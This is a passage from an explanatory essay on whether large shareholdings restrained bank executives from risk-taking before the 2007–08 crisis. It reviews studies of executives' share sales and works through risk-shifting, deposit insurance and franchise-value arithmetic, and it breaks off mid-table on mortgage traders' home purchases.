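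The true gains were probably larger, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted a bonus or sale as zero when the bank did not have to disclose it. For three of the Lehman executives, they also had to use the value of holdings first disclosed between 2003 and 2007, when the shares had already risen a lot. Only one of the ten executives shows a loss, and he is one of those three.

The two chiefs fared very differently, which the team totals don't show. Cayne received $289 million from shares and $87.5 million in bonuses, and his remaining stock was worth $11.7 million, for a total of $388 million. He started with $360 million, so he gained $28 million in more than eight years. Given the dates of the payments, that is a return of less than 2% a year after inflation, including the bonuses he received for his work. Without the bonuses, he lost about $60 million.

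Fuld received $523 million and started with $301 million, a gain of $222 million. Without his bonuses, he gained $160 million. Almost half of his share income came in 2005 and 2006, when Lehman was building up the real estate holdings that later ruined it.

Cayne also sold much less of his stake than the others. By the end of 2007 he had sold 2.7 million shares and kept more than twice as many. Three of his senior colleagues at Bear Stearns had together sold 5.4 million and kept only 1.1 million. Fuld had sold 12.4 million shares, adjusted for stock splits, and kept 10.9 million. Cayne is therefore a fairly good example of an executive who still held his stake when the loss came, but his three colleagues are not.

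### Selling under a five-year lock

Both banks generally required executives to wait five years before selling shares they received as pay. A waiting period like this mainly restricts executives who joined recently.

Suppose an executive receives 100,000 shares every January from 1995 and can sell each batch after five years. The first batch can be sold in January 2000. Each January after that, another batch becomes sellable as a new one arrives, so an executive who sells promptly keeps holding 500,000 shares while selling 100,000 a year at the current price. If the company fails in December 2007, the executive has sold eight batches and loses the other five.

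Nearly all the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had held senior jobs throughout the period, and as a group they took money out every year. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had good reason to care about the short-term share price, even though each award was locked up for a long time. The researchers also checked whether Fuld was only selling shares from before Lehman went public. The shares he held when Lehman listed in 1994, and those he bought over the next two years, could have brought in at most $103 million, so the rest of his proceeds must have come from shares he had received as pay.

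Lehman's options had weaker restrictions. Executives could exercise those granted in February 2000 after four and a half years, or sooner if the share price stayed above certain levels for 15 out of 20 trading days. The price passed all of those levels the same year, so its fast rise allowed executives to cash out early.

### Fourteen large institutions

Two banks are too few to say much about bank chiefs in general. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, did a similar calculation for the chief executives of 14 large American institutions, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Countrywide and AIG. Between 2000 and 2008 these chiefs together received $1,771 million from trading their own companies' shares, net of purchases, and $891 million in salaries and bonuses, for a total of $2,662 million. The shares they held in 2008 lost $2,013 million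 that year, which left them $649 million ahead.

Bhagat and Bolton use executives' overall gains and losses to choose between two explanations of the crisis. Executives who knowingly took risks that were bad for long-term shareholders should have made money overall while the shareholders lost it, whereas executives who failed to foresee the risks should have lost money too. The chief executives made money overall at ten of the 14 institutions, and Bhagat and Bolton conclude that pay had led to excessive risk-taking.

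However, the surplus depends on the starting date. It falls to $52 million if the count starts in 2002 and becomes a deficit of $412 million if it starts in 2004. Bhagat and Bolton count only the losses of 2008, so the loss stays the same, while each earlier year adds pay and share sales. With an early enough start, almost any well-paid executive will come out ahead. Bhagat and Bolton start in 2000 because banks began to issue many more subprime mortgage securities around then. They also point out that the total from 2004 would be positive if Lehman is excluded.

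A more serious problem is that several institutions changed their chief executive. AIG's chief held about $3.3 billion of its stock in 2000, but Bhagat and Bolton record a loss of only $20 million for AIG's chief in 2008, because a successor with far fewer shares was in charge by then. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch replaced their chiefs in late 2007. Together they account for $369 million of the $649 million surplus, which combines the earlier chiefs' sales with the newer chiefs' small losses.

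Countrywide is a much clearer case, since Angelo Mozilo ran it throughout. He received $402 million from trading its shares and $90 million in salary and bonuses. His stake at the end of 2006 was worth $321 million, so he would have been about $170 million ahead even if he had lost all of it. In 2007 he filed more than 30 reports of using options to buy exactly 70,000 shares and selling them immediately, and another 30 for batches of 46,000. Fahlenbrach and Stulz excluded sales of this kind when they found that most chief executives had not sold.

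Bhagat and Bolton also compared the 14 chiefs with those of smaller banks, grouped by whether the bank took money from the bailout that the US government began in October 2008. At the median, the 14 chiefs' net sales from 2000 to 2008 equalled 60% of what their stakes had been worth in 2000. The figure was 18% at 49 banks that took bailout money later and 4% at 37 banks that took none.

This is better evidence than the surplus, because chiefs at all these banks had reason to sell some shares to spread their risk. The 14 institutions were much bigger than the others, though, and may have paid their chiefs more stock relative to what the chiefs already owned. The surplus does not set the 14 apart, because the average chief at the banks that took no bailout money also came out ahead, by $9.8 million. An executive's pay over nine years will usually exceed one year's loss, whether or not the executive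 gambled.

### What to subtract

Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that Fuld gained $222 million, while Bhagat and Bolton calculated that he lost $311 million. The results differ mainly because Bebchuk and colleagues subtracted the value of his stake in 2000, and Bhagat and Bolton subtracted what it lost in 2008. People who say the collapse cost him almost a billion dollars subtract what his remaining shares were worth at their peak in early 2007.

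| Amount subtracted from the money taken out | Bear Stearns chief | Lehman chief |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake at the start of 2000 | +$28 million | +$222 million |
| Value the stake lost during 2008 | +$2 million | −$311 million |
| Peak value of the shares still held in 2008 | −$575 million | −$408 million |

Each row uses a different baseline. Subtracting the value in 2000 shows that both chiefs ended the period richer than they began it. Subtracting the peak value shows how much worse off they were than if the shares had stayed at their highest price, though the risks may have produced that price.

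To tell whether risk-taking paid, we would need to know what the same executives would have earned by running their banks carefully. Suppose a reckless chief executive takes out $500 million over eight years and then loses every remaining share, while a careful one takes out $300 million and still has shares at the end. Recklessness paid better only if the careful executive's remaining shares are worth less than $200 million.

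No one has that comparison for Bear Stearns or Lehman. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives would have made much more if the banks had survived, and that they had strong reasons to want this. The executives' lifetime gains therefore do not prove that they profited from the risks, but the gains do undermine the claim that the collapse ruined them, and with it the argument that they had too much to lose to have a reason to gamble.

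### A trade that usually makes money

Bhagat and Bolton use an example to explain how the freedom to sell could make a bad gamble attractive. A bank can enter a trade that has six equally likely results each year. Five of them earn $500 million and the sixth loses $5 billion. The average result is

(5 × $500 million − $5,000 million) ÷ 6 ≈ −$417 million,

so the bank should refuse. But only its executives know how bad the sixth result is. Investors believe that it would be a loss of $1 billion, and on that belief the average is

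(5 × $500 million − $1,000 million) ÷ 6 = +$250 million.

Investors therefore bid up the shares when the bank enters the trade. In the example, the chief executive owns 100 million shares and sells $200 million worth after a good year raises the price by $3. The bank has a 58% chance of getting through three years without the big loss. If the loss comes after that, the chief executive still has a lot of money from shares already sold.

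The scheme works only if investors don't know about the $5 billion and the chief is free to sell. If investors knew, the share price would fall as soon as the bank entered the trade. A later loss would probably reduce the value of the chief's shares too if the chief had to hold them until some years after leaving the job.

However, only a small part of the $200 million is a reason to make the trade. If the shares rose from $50 to $53, the chief sold about 3.8 million of them and made $11 million more than without the trade. The chief could have made the other $189 million by selling the same shares at $50. The chief also still owns 96 million shares in a bank that may lose $5 billion. On these numbers, the trade is worth it only if the chief can sell many more shares before the bad year arrives, or collects large bonuses in the meantime.

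### Diversifying or getting out

Bhagat and Bolton emphasize that the 14 chief executives sold about 100 times as much stock on the open market as they bought there. Arnold Kling, writing on the economics site Econlib (2011), thought we could learn very little from this. Executives receive stock as pay and depend on the same company for their jobs, so they should want to sell some shares and own other things. Buying more would be financially risky and could expose them to accusations of illegal insider trading. If they had been scheming, Kling argued, they would have bought shares early in the decade and sold them late.

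Bhagat and Bolton had already acknowledged that chief executives have good reasons to diversify, and that an executive who receives shares has to sell them to get cash. They thought this only partly explained why sales so far exceeded purchases. But a chief executive who receives 100,000 shares a year and sells 100,000 will have far more sales than purchases without reducing their stake.

In 2007, the chief executives kept many shares that they were free to sell. Another objection is that they would have sold these shares if they had expected ruin. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not see a collapse coming, but argue that an executive can have a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date without expecting it soon.

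Bebchuk and colleagues also concede that having such a reason is different from acting on it. Executives who saw no danger would have made the same decisions under any pay plan. They therefore claim only that pay may have influenced the risks these banks took, and that the paper losses are not grounds for ruling this out. Their figures support that claim. Bhagat and Bolton make the stronger claim that pay caused excessive risk-taking, which their figures do not establish.

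### Who sold, and when

The timing of the sales can help separate the two motives. Executives who only want to diversify have no special reason to sell faster when their own bank is in trouble. Cziraki (2011), in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*, therefore compared sales at banks that turned out to be heavily exposed to the crisis with sales at other banks. He sorted 100 American banks into three groups by how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008, then looked back at how their executives and directors, whom he calls insiders, had traded their own shares in the banks.

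An earlier version of Cziraki's *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (2018) found no difference in insider selling between the best and worst groups in 2004 and 2005. A gap opened in mid-2006, when a national index of house prices fell for the first time in years. Chief executives in the worst group, who typically sold about 4% of their holdings a year, sold an extra 9% in 2006. The published version found that insiders at banks with high exposure to housing were 20% more likely to sell than insiders at banks with low exposure, and that the difference was larger for chief executives.

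Diversification alone does not easily explain this, because the two groups' shares had done about equally well in 2005 and 2006 and Cziraki controlled for how much stock each bank granted. The extra selling also began at least a year before bank shares fell. Cziraki concludes that insiders did not foresee the fall in house prices, but understood their own bank's exposure better than investors did and sold when prices began to fall. He acknowledges that some unmeasured trait of the riskier banks could have caused both the risks and the later sales.

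This fits with the finding that chief executives kept their shares in 2007 and 2008, since much of the extra selling came earlier. A chief executive who sells an extra 9% of a stake in a year also still has most of it when the crash comes.

In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (2016), Peydró, Akin and Marin found signs of even earlier selling. They measured how much the top five executives at each of 170 banks increased their share sales between January 2005 and March 2006, before house prices peaked. Banks where sales had risen by one standard deviation more had returns about 7 percentage points lower in the crisis. Among banks with above-average exposure to real estate, the difference was 13 points. Sales by independent directors and less senior officers did not predict returns, as one would expect if only the top executives knew enough to anticipate the crisis.

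This contradicts Cziraki's finding that nothing unusual happened before 2006. Peydró and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger sample, their focus on the top five executives, and their use of each bank's return instead of broad groups. They think executives stopped selling unusually large amounts once house prices began to fall, because sales just before a crash can bring prosecution. That would also explain why executives who sensed danger kept so many shares. But it makes the theory hard to disprove, because heavy selling and a lack of selling can both count as foresight, depending on the date.

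Peydró and colleagues also found that banks whose executives had sold the most shares did not go on to reduce their borrowing, real estate lending or dividends any more than other banks did. The executives may have lacked the time or the power to change course. Still, the ownership argument assumes that worried owners will make the company safer, and owners who can sell their shares have an easier way to protect their money.

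Adebambo, Brockman and Yan (2015), in *Anticipating the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, reached the opposite conclusion about insiders by comparing managers and directors of financial firms with those of other companies. In every six-month period from 2006 to 2008, insiders at financial firms bought more of their own company's stock, net of sales, than insiders elsewhere did. Adebambo, Brockman and Yan conclude that the crisis owed more to "flawed judgment" than to flawed incentives.

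But this comparison averages over the whole financial sector, so it could miss heavy selling by a few hundred worried insiders at the most exposed banks if thousands of insiders elsewhere were confident. Adebambo and colleagues also left out sales of shares that insiders had bought by exercising options. At the banks Cziraki studied, such sales made up roughly 30% to 50% of all stock sales. The result is good evidence that most insiders in finance did not see the crisis coming, but it is little help in judging whether those at the riskiest banks sold more than their peers.

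### When contracts allow early sales

The ownership argument is about how executives ran their companies, but sales records only show what they did with their shares. An executive who can sell next year may take more risk today, even if he or she never sells. So it also helps to compare executives by how soon their contracts let them sell.

Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, found that firms whose chief executives could sell more of their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages. These firms were also more likely to get into financial distress, and their shares had lower risk-adjusted returns during the crisis. This is closer to a test of the second premise than adding up the money executives took out, because it links how soon executives could sell to what their companies did.

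Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2019) found in *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy* that banks with publicly traded shares relaxed their mortgage standards more than privately held banks did during the housing boom. The difference was greater where the chief executive was more focused on the short term. They also found that counties that depended more on such banks later had deeper downturns.

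Both findings support the idea that executives are less cautious when they can soon sell their stakes. They do not prove that the contracts caused the risk-taking, since a board that wants fast growth may both choose an impatient chief executive and let that person sell early.

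## Why owning shares can reward risk

An executive who could never sell their shares might still have good reason to gamble with the company. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so when a company has large debts, a gamble can make shareholders money on average even if it reduces the value of the company as a whole.

### Shares as options

Shares in an indebted company work much like share options, which their owner can use or ignore. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can pay it and keep what is left, or they can leave the company to the lenders and owe nothing more.

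The economist Robert Merton built a theory of debt on this likeness. Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, applied to companies' debts a method that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had devised for options. Merton (1977), in *On the Pricing of Contingent Claims and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, gives the payoffs on the day the debt falls due:

value of the shares = max(assets − debt, 0)

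value of the debt = min(assets, debt)

The values of a company's shares and its debt add up to the value of its assets, so any loss that the shareholders escape falls on the lenders. Shares in a company with a lot of debt therefore gain from volatility, as options do.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion. It can follow a safe plan that brings its assets to $101 billion, or take a gamble that is equally likely to bring them to $109 billion or $89 billion.

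| In $ billions | Assets | Lenders get | Shares are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 101 | 95 | 6 |
| Gamble succeeds | 109 | 95 | 14 |
| Gamble fails | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| Average of the gamble | 99 | 92 | 7 |

On average, the gamble leaves the bank $2 billion poorer than the safe plan would, but the shareholders gain $1 billion because the lenders lose $3 billion. Taking such a gamble is called risk-shifting, because the gains go to shareholders while lenders or the public bear part of the losses.

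If an executive cares only about the average payoff, a bigger stake increases the incentive to gamble in proportion to its size. An executive with 0.1% of the shares can expect $6 million from the safe plan and $7 million from the gamble, a gain of $1 million. With 10% of the shares, the figures are $600 million and $700 million, a gain of $100 million.

Less debt would make the gamble less attractive to shareholders. If the bank owes D billion dollars, its shares are worth 101 − D under the safe plan and (109 − D)/2 on average under the gamble, for any D between 89 and 101. The gamble is better for shareholders only when D is more than 93. With debts of $90 billion, the safe plan gives them $11 billion and the gamble $9.5 billion. So an executive with a fixed percentage stake would favor the gamble only if the bank had enough debt, which fits Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú's finding that large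 stakes were associated with failure mainly at highly leveraged firms.

### What else the executive owns

Most people dislike risk, so they don't judge a gamble by its average payoff alone. Economists often represent this dislike by assuming that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of satisfaction, and losing nearly everything causes a very large drop in satisfaction.

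Take the executive with 0.1% of the bank, whose stake will be worth $6 million under the safe plan and either $14 million or nothing under the gamble. If the executive has only $1 million elsewhere, the comparison (in millions) is

safe plan: ln(1 + 6) = 1.95

gamble: ½ ln(1 + 14) + ½ ln(1 + 0) = 1.35

and the executive refuses the gamble. With $20 million elsewhere it becomes

safe plan: ln(20 + 6) = 3.258

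gamble: ½ ln(20 + 14) + ½ ln(20 + 0) = 3.261

and the executive narrowly accepts. The switch comes at $18 million of other wealth, three times what the stake is worth under the safe plan.

The ownership argument is strongest on the size of the stake. If the executive with $20 million elsewhere had twice as large a stake, he or she would turn the gamble down, because the switch to accepting it would come at $36 million of other wealth. A larger stake can therefore make someone who dislikes risk more cautious, as long as the person's other wealth does not also grow, as it does when he or she cashes out shares.

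This gamble fails half the time, so an executive would need three times the stake in other wealth to take it. A gamble that seldom fails requires much less. The strategy described earlier had nine chances in ten of adding $30 million to a $100 million stake and one chance in ten of wiping it out. On the same assumption about satisfaction, an executive with about $14 million elsewhere would take it. For Fuld's $911.5 million stake, the equivalent is about $127 million, and he took in $461 million from Lehman shares between 2000 and 2008. Nobody knows what odds he thought he faced or how much he minded risk, and someone more cautious than this assumption implies would want more wealth elsewhere. But even a stake that large may not have been enough to make a gamble on Lehman's survival unattractive to him.

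Researchers seldom know what executives own outside their companies. But Spong and Sullivan worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, so for *The effect of wealth and ownership on firm performance* (2005) they could use bank examiners' reports, which record directors' personal wealth. They studied 260 small banks, each with less than $1 billion of assets. At 100 of them, the officer who ran the bank day to day belonged to the family or group with the largest block of shares. The other 160 had hired managers.

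Spong and Sullivan measured risk by distance to default, the number of standard deviations a bank's income would have to fall to use up its capital. A higher number means a safer bank. On average, owner-managers had 86% of their personal wealth in the bank, compared with 21% for hired managers. Yet distance to default averaged 20.58 for owner-managed banks and 18.96 for the rest, which is not a statistically significant difference.

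That simple comparison mixes the share of the bank that managers own with the share of their wealth invested in it. Spong and Sullivan separated the two in a regression and found that banks were riskier when hired managers owned more of the shares, but safer when managers had a larger share of their wealth in the bank. The two effects were of similar size. Among owner-managers, owning more of the bank was not significantly linked to risk.

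This is close to what the worked example predicts, and it is the best evidence for a qualified form of the ownership argument, that a stake makes people careful if they have little other wealth. But these were small community banks, where the average owner-manager was worth $1.7 million. A few million dollars more outside the bank would have made that person far less dependent on the stake. The chiefs of the largest banks had been building up wealth outside their banks for years.

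### Lenders with no reason to object

In the example, the lenders lose $3 billion on average and do nothing about it. Lenders who expected the gamble would normally charge more interest, but deposit insurance removes much of that pressure because depositors have little reason to find out what the bank does with money the government guarantees.

If all $95 billion of the bank's debts were insured deposits, the insurer would pay out $6 billion whenever the gamble failed, or $3 billion on average. The insurer could discourage the gamble by charging the shareholders $3 billion in advance for taking it. The gamble would then be worth $4 billion to them and the safe plan $6 billion. A fee that is the same for safe and risky banks would not discourage the gamble.

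The insurer can also monitor the bank for taxpayers, but regulators have interests of their own. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) summarizes Edward Kane's argument that regulators who expect to leave office soon have reason to let a failing bank keep operating, because the losses will then fall to their successors.

Something like the worked example happened in the 1980s to American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Rising interest rates had sharply cut the value of their old mortgages, so many had little capital left. As Demsetz and her co-authors describe it, many owners gambled, using insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. Many associations failed, and taxpayers bailed out the fund that insured their deposits.

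Cebenoyan, Cooperman and Register (1995) expected managers with large shareholdings to weigh the subsidy from deposit insurance against whatever consequences regulators attached to risk. In *Deregulation, Reregulation, Equity Ownership, and S&L Risk-Taking*, they report greater risk at savings and loan associations where managers owned a large share of the stock.

Pay at ordinary banks may have moved in the same direction. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a 1995 study by Crawford, Ezzell and Miles, who found that chief executives' pay became more closely tied to shareholders' returns after deregulation, and that the change was greater at banks with less capital. Shareholders of those banks gain the most from risk if the deposit insurer doesn't charge for it.

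Bear Stearns and Lehman borrowed mostly from other financial firms, so deposit insurance mattered less for them than the expectation of a bailout. Bhagat and Bolton point out that a large bank near failure can claim that taxpayers should rescue it because its collapse would badly damage the economy. Lenders who expect a rescue will lend to a risky bank at low interest rates. The rescue of Bear Stearns protected its lenders far better than its shareholders.

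A rescue can also help shareholders directly if the government puts money into a bank and leaves the old shares worth something. In the example, if the shares were still worth $2 billion after the gamble failed, the gamble's average value to shareholders would rise from $7 billion to $8 billion.

Lenders still cared somewhat about risk. Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt because its overnight lenders were about to leave, and they would have had no reason to leave if they had been sure of a rescue. But overnight lenders protect themselves mainly by getting out quickly, which does little to stop a bank from taking a gamble that will look fine for several years.

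### Harm larger than the company

Lenders choose to do business with the company, but its failures can also harm people who have no contract with it. The usual legal remedy is to make the company pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when it cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, since the most it can lose is $100 million.

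In Shavell's model, spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)·L. A risk-neutral company with assets y smaller than L will instead minimize x + p(x)·y. It therefore takes too little care, and it may enter a dangerous business it should have stayed out of.

A company worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $80 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But shareholders can lose no more than the $10 billion the company is worth, so the measure would save them only $50 million a year on average, and they are better off without it. An executive who owns 5% of the company would bear $4 million of the cost and receive $2.5 million of the savings. Doubling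 the stake would double both figures.

This is the main problem with the premise that what would harm others would also harm the stake. The first $10 billion of harm from the accident wipes out the stake's value, so the other $90 billion has no effect on the calculation. The executive also has more protection than Shavell's injurer, who can lose everything he owns, because the company's assets don't include the executive's house and savings.

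So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which the company owes damages whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it owes damages only if it failed to take due care. If courts regard the $80 million measure as due care, a company that buys it escapes liability and saves an average of $100 million a year, so the shareholders want the measure. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can secure proper care from companies that could not pay for all the harm they might do, though not from those whose assets are very small. The rule also requires courts to know what proper care is.

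Liability insurance is a less reliable remedy than it looks. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for harm he would never have had to pay for himself, so many people in that position will rationally buy none. Those who do buy insurance become more careful only if the insurer can observe their care and adjust the premium.

Shareholders do not pay for harm that nobody can sue over, such as job losses in the recession, however much the company is worth.

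### Banks under their owners' control

If shares reward risk at indebted banks, then banks where shareholders have more power should take more risk. In *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990) compared American banks controlled by stockholders with banks controlled by managers. They expected stockholders to want more risk than managers, and to get more of it when regulation loosened. During the relative deregulation of 1979–82, the stockholder-controlled banks did take significantly more risk.

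The same pattern appears in other countries. *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009) describes a cross-country study by Luc Laeven and Ross Levine, who found that banks with a large controlling shareholder were generally riskier. The link was weaker where shareholders had strong legal protection. Stricter regulation was associated with less risk at banks with many small owners, but with more risk at banks with a large controlling shareholder. Perhaps powerful owners make up for profits lost to one rule by taking risks that the rule does not cover.

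Many controlling shareholders have other investments and no job at the bank, so they have less to fear from its failure than an executive with a big stake does. These studies are evidence about what shareholders want from a bank, and they apply to executives to the extent that owning equity makes executives want the same thing.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and had not been less risky beforehand. Conventional standards of good governance favor such boards, with features such as independent directors and well-run committees. Many people blamed the crisis on banks that fell short of these standards.

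The final sample had 164 banks from 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets. According to Todesco's Bocconi University article, *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, the banks' shares lost an average of 52% between July 2007 and December 2008. The worst-performing quarter of banks lost 85%, and the best-performing quarter lost 15%. In 2006, the banks that later did worst had gained 39%, more than the 26% gained by those that later did best.

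In the 2009 version of the study, which covered 98 banks from 20 countries, Beltratti and Stulz scored each board on 25 attributes. Among banks in the same country, each additional point on the board index was associated with a return 5 percentage points lower during the crisis. The worst-performing quarter of banks averaged 13.8 points and the best-performing quarter 10.8, a difference that corresponds to about 15 percentage points of return.

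Banks with shareholder-friendly boards do not seem to have done worse just because those boards made managers admit bad news sooner. If that were the reason, these banks should have held up better in the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy, when investors feared hidden losses most, but they did worse in that month too. Among 41 banks with data on write-downs (reductions in the stated value of assets), those with friendlier boards also wrote down more relative to their size. Stulz (2012) reported in a later talk that banks with such boards had been closer to default in 2006.

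In their own summary, *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), Beltratti and Stulz suggest that these banks took risks that the market rewarded at the time but that later led to unexpectedly large losses. They do not conclude that good governance is bad. Their evidence, like Fahlenbrach and Stulz's, is limited because it comes from one crisis and mostly uses returns as a proxy for risk. They also found no link between crisis returns and having a shareholder with more than 25% of the bank, which seems at odds with Laeven and Levine's result. However, only about a fifth of the 98 banks had such a shareholder, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

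### Pressure to keep dancing

Shareholders can also push executives toward risk without giving them shares. In July 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would become complicated when the music stopped, but that while it played "you've got to get up and dance". He added that Citigroup was still dancing. He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, though people have since quoted the remark as a summary of the whole boom. He lost his job that November, after Citigroup announced heavy losses on mortgages.

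Prince evidently knew that the lending could not go on forever. But a bank that stopped early would lose business to its rivals, and its chief would have to explain the lower profits. Fahlenbrach and Stulz consider the possibility that investors put too much weight on short-run results. If so, chief executives may have expanded into subprime mortgage securities because they feared losing their jobs if their banks did not grow, even where slower growth would have been better for shareholders in the long run.

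A large stake offers little protection from this pressure and may add to it. Suppose a cautious chief executive with $100 million of shares stays out of a booming market, and disappointed investors push the share price down by 10%. The executive immediately loses $10 million. Staying out may avoid a disaster years later, but nobody can be sure that the disaster would have happened.

Some of the investors applying this pressure were professionals. Cheng and colleagues found that institutional investors, such as mutual funds, held larger stakes in the financial firms with high risk and high pay. Bill Miller of Legg Mason, one of the country's best-known fund managers, supported Bear Stearns and held an unusually large amount of its stock. At least as many analysts covered the high-risk firms as covered other firms, so it is hard to argue that managers were hiding from scrutiny. Cheng and colleagues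 think some of these investors understood that the firms were risky.

### What makes shareholders cautious

The worked example leaves out what happens after the gamble. A bank that survives can go on earning profits for decades, and shareholders lose those profits if it fails. If the future profits are worth F billion today, the safe plan is worth 6 + F to shareholders and the gamble is worth 7 + F/2, because they keep F only half the time. They prefer the safe plan whenever F is more than 2, which is 2% of the bank's assets.

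Economists call this franchise value. Part of it is the bank's relationships with borrowers it knows well, which are hard to sell if the bank fails. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention another part, the derivatives business. A bank usually needs a high credit rating to trade derivatives, so it may lose that business by taking on too much debt.

In a 1990 study described by Demsetz and colleagues, Michael Keeley used franchise value to explain why American banks became riskier in the 1980s. For the first 45 years of federal deposit insurance, regulations kept new competitors out and limited price competition, which made a bank license valuable. Deregulation and rivals such as money market funds then reduced bank profits, so banks, which had had deposit insurance all along, now had less to lose by taking risks.

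Demsetz and colleagues studied how franchise value and ownership together related to risk at 367 American bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995. They measured risk by the volatility of a bank's shares, and franchise value by how much the bank's market value exceeded the book value of its tangible assets. Banks with higher franchise value were less risky. Ownership was linked to risk only among banks with low franchise value. In that group, banks whose managers and directors owned shares took more risk than banks where they owned none.

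Once these insiders owned any shares, the amount made no difference. Demsetz and her colleagues suspect that owning any shares is a sign that a bank pays its managers for performance in some way. Banks with low franchise value and no insider shareholdings made up only about 4% of the sample. Most of them gave insiders some shares within a year, and these banks then became riskier. The group was small and the period was calm, but the increase in risk is the opposite of what the ownership argument predicts.

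Franchise value, the value of a bank's expected future profits, also deters risk-taking less in a boom than its size would suggest. In 2006, investors expected large future profits from businesses such as packaging mortgages into securities. A chief executive who wanted to preserve those profits had to keep the bank in the businesses that were putting it at risk.

Managers also risk losing their jobs. Their skills and standing may be worth little elsewhere, so they may prefer a safer bank than the shareholders do. Demsetz and colleagues note that this caution can bring a bank's choices closer to what the deposit insurer would want. But owning shares can cancel it.

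The earlier example of the bank with $100 billion of assets shows this, if we ignore the manager's dislike of risk and assume that keeping the job is worth $20 million. A manager with 0.5% of the shares compares $50 million from the safe plan ($30 million of shares plus the job) with an average of $45 million from the gamble, and chooses the safe plan. A manager with 2% compares $140 million with $150 million and gambles. The gamble becomes the better choice once the manager owns more than 1% of the shares.

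Large holdings may also make an executive's job more secure. *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, a study of 306 financial firms in 31 countries, found that firms were more likely to replace their chief executives after large losses if insiders owned less of the firm. Independent boards and institutional investors also made replacement more likely. An executive with a large block of votes has less reason to worry about being fired for a gamble that goes wrong, as long as the company survives.

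The arithmetic suggests two remedies, the first of which is more capital. Bhagat and Bolton argue that shares stop giving managers good incentives as the value of a bank's equity approaches zero, so banks should raise much more of their money from shareholders. In the example, reducing the debt below $93 billion was enough, though a riskier gamble would require a larger reduction.

The other remedy is to change what executives own. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite several papers arguing that banks with a lot of debt should tie pay less closely to the share price than other companies. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann went further and proposed tying executives' pay to a fixed percentage of a set of the bank's securities that includes common shares, preferred shares and bonds. Debt-like pay, such as a pension that disappears if the company fails, relies on the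 same idea.

An executive who received 0.1% of the value of all the claims on the example bank would get $101 million from the safe plan and an average of $99 million from the gamble, so would have no reason to gamble. But if lenders are confident of a bailout, the price of the bank's bonds will barely fall when it takes on more risk, and an executive who owns some of them will lose little. Bond prices also don't reflect harm to people who have no claim on the bank.

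## Losses the executives did not expect

The calculations so far assume that the executive knows the odds. But a stake can deter executives only from risks they recognize, and many bank chiefs may have kept their shares through 2007 because they thought their banks were sound.

Misjudging the odds can matter more than the size of the stake. The earlier gamble with a $100 million stake had a one in ten chance of ruin. On the same assumptions, an executive with only $1 million in other wealth would refuse it, but would accept if the chance of ruin were below 5.3%. The executive would therefore accept the gamble if he or she wrongly believed the chance was 4%. Doubling both the stake and the possible gain lowers the limit only to 4.7%, so the executive would still accept.

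It is hard to find out what bankers believed at the time because many later had reason to say that nobody could have known, but some of the best evidence comes from their houses.

### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied people who worked in securitization, which turns loans into tradable securities. They drew names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had 400 people who worked with mortgages. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, below the top executives but close to the market. They worked at 176 firms, including Lehman, Countrywide and Citigroup, and many of them priced and traded mortgage securities.

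The researchers used public records to track each person's home purchases and sales. They did the same for two groups with no special knowledge of housing: 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, often at similar financial firms, and 400 lawyers who worked outside real estate law and were matched to the managers by age and place of work.

If the managers expected a crash, they might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, before prices fell. This is a demanding test, because moving is expensive and even someone sure of a crash may not know when it will come. A cautious person could more easily have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. The researchers left first-home purchases out of the test of buying, since people often buy a first home when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market.

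| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
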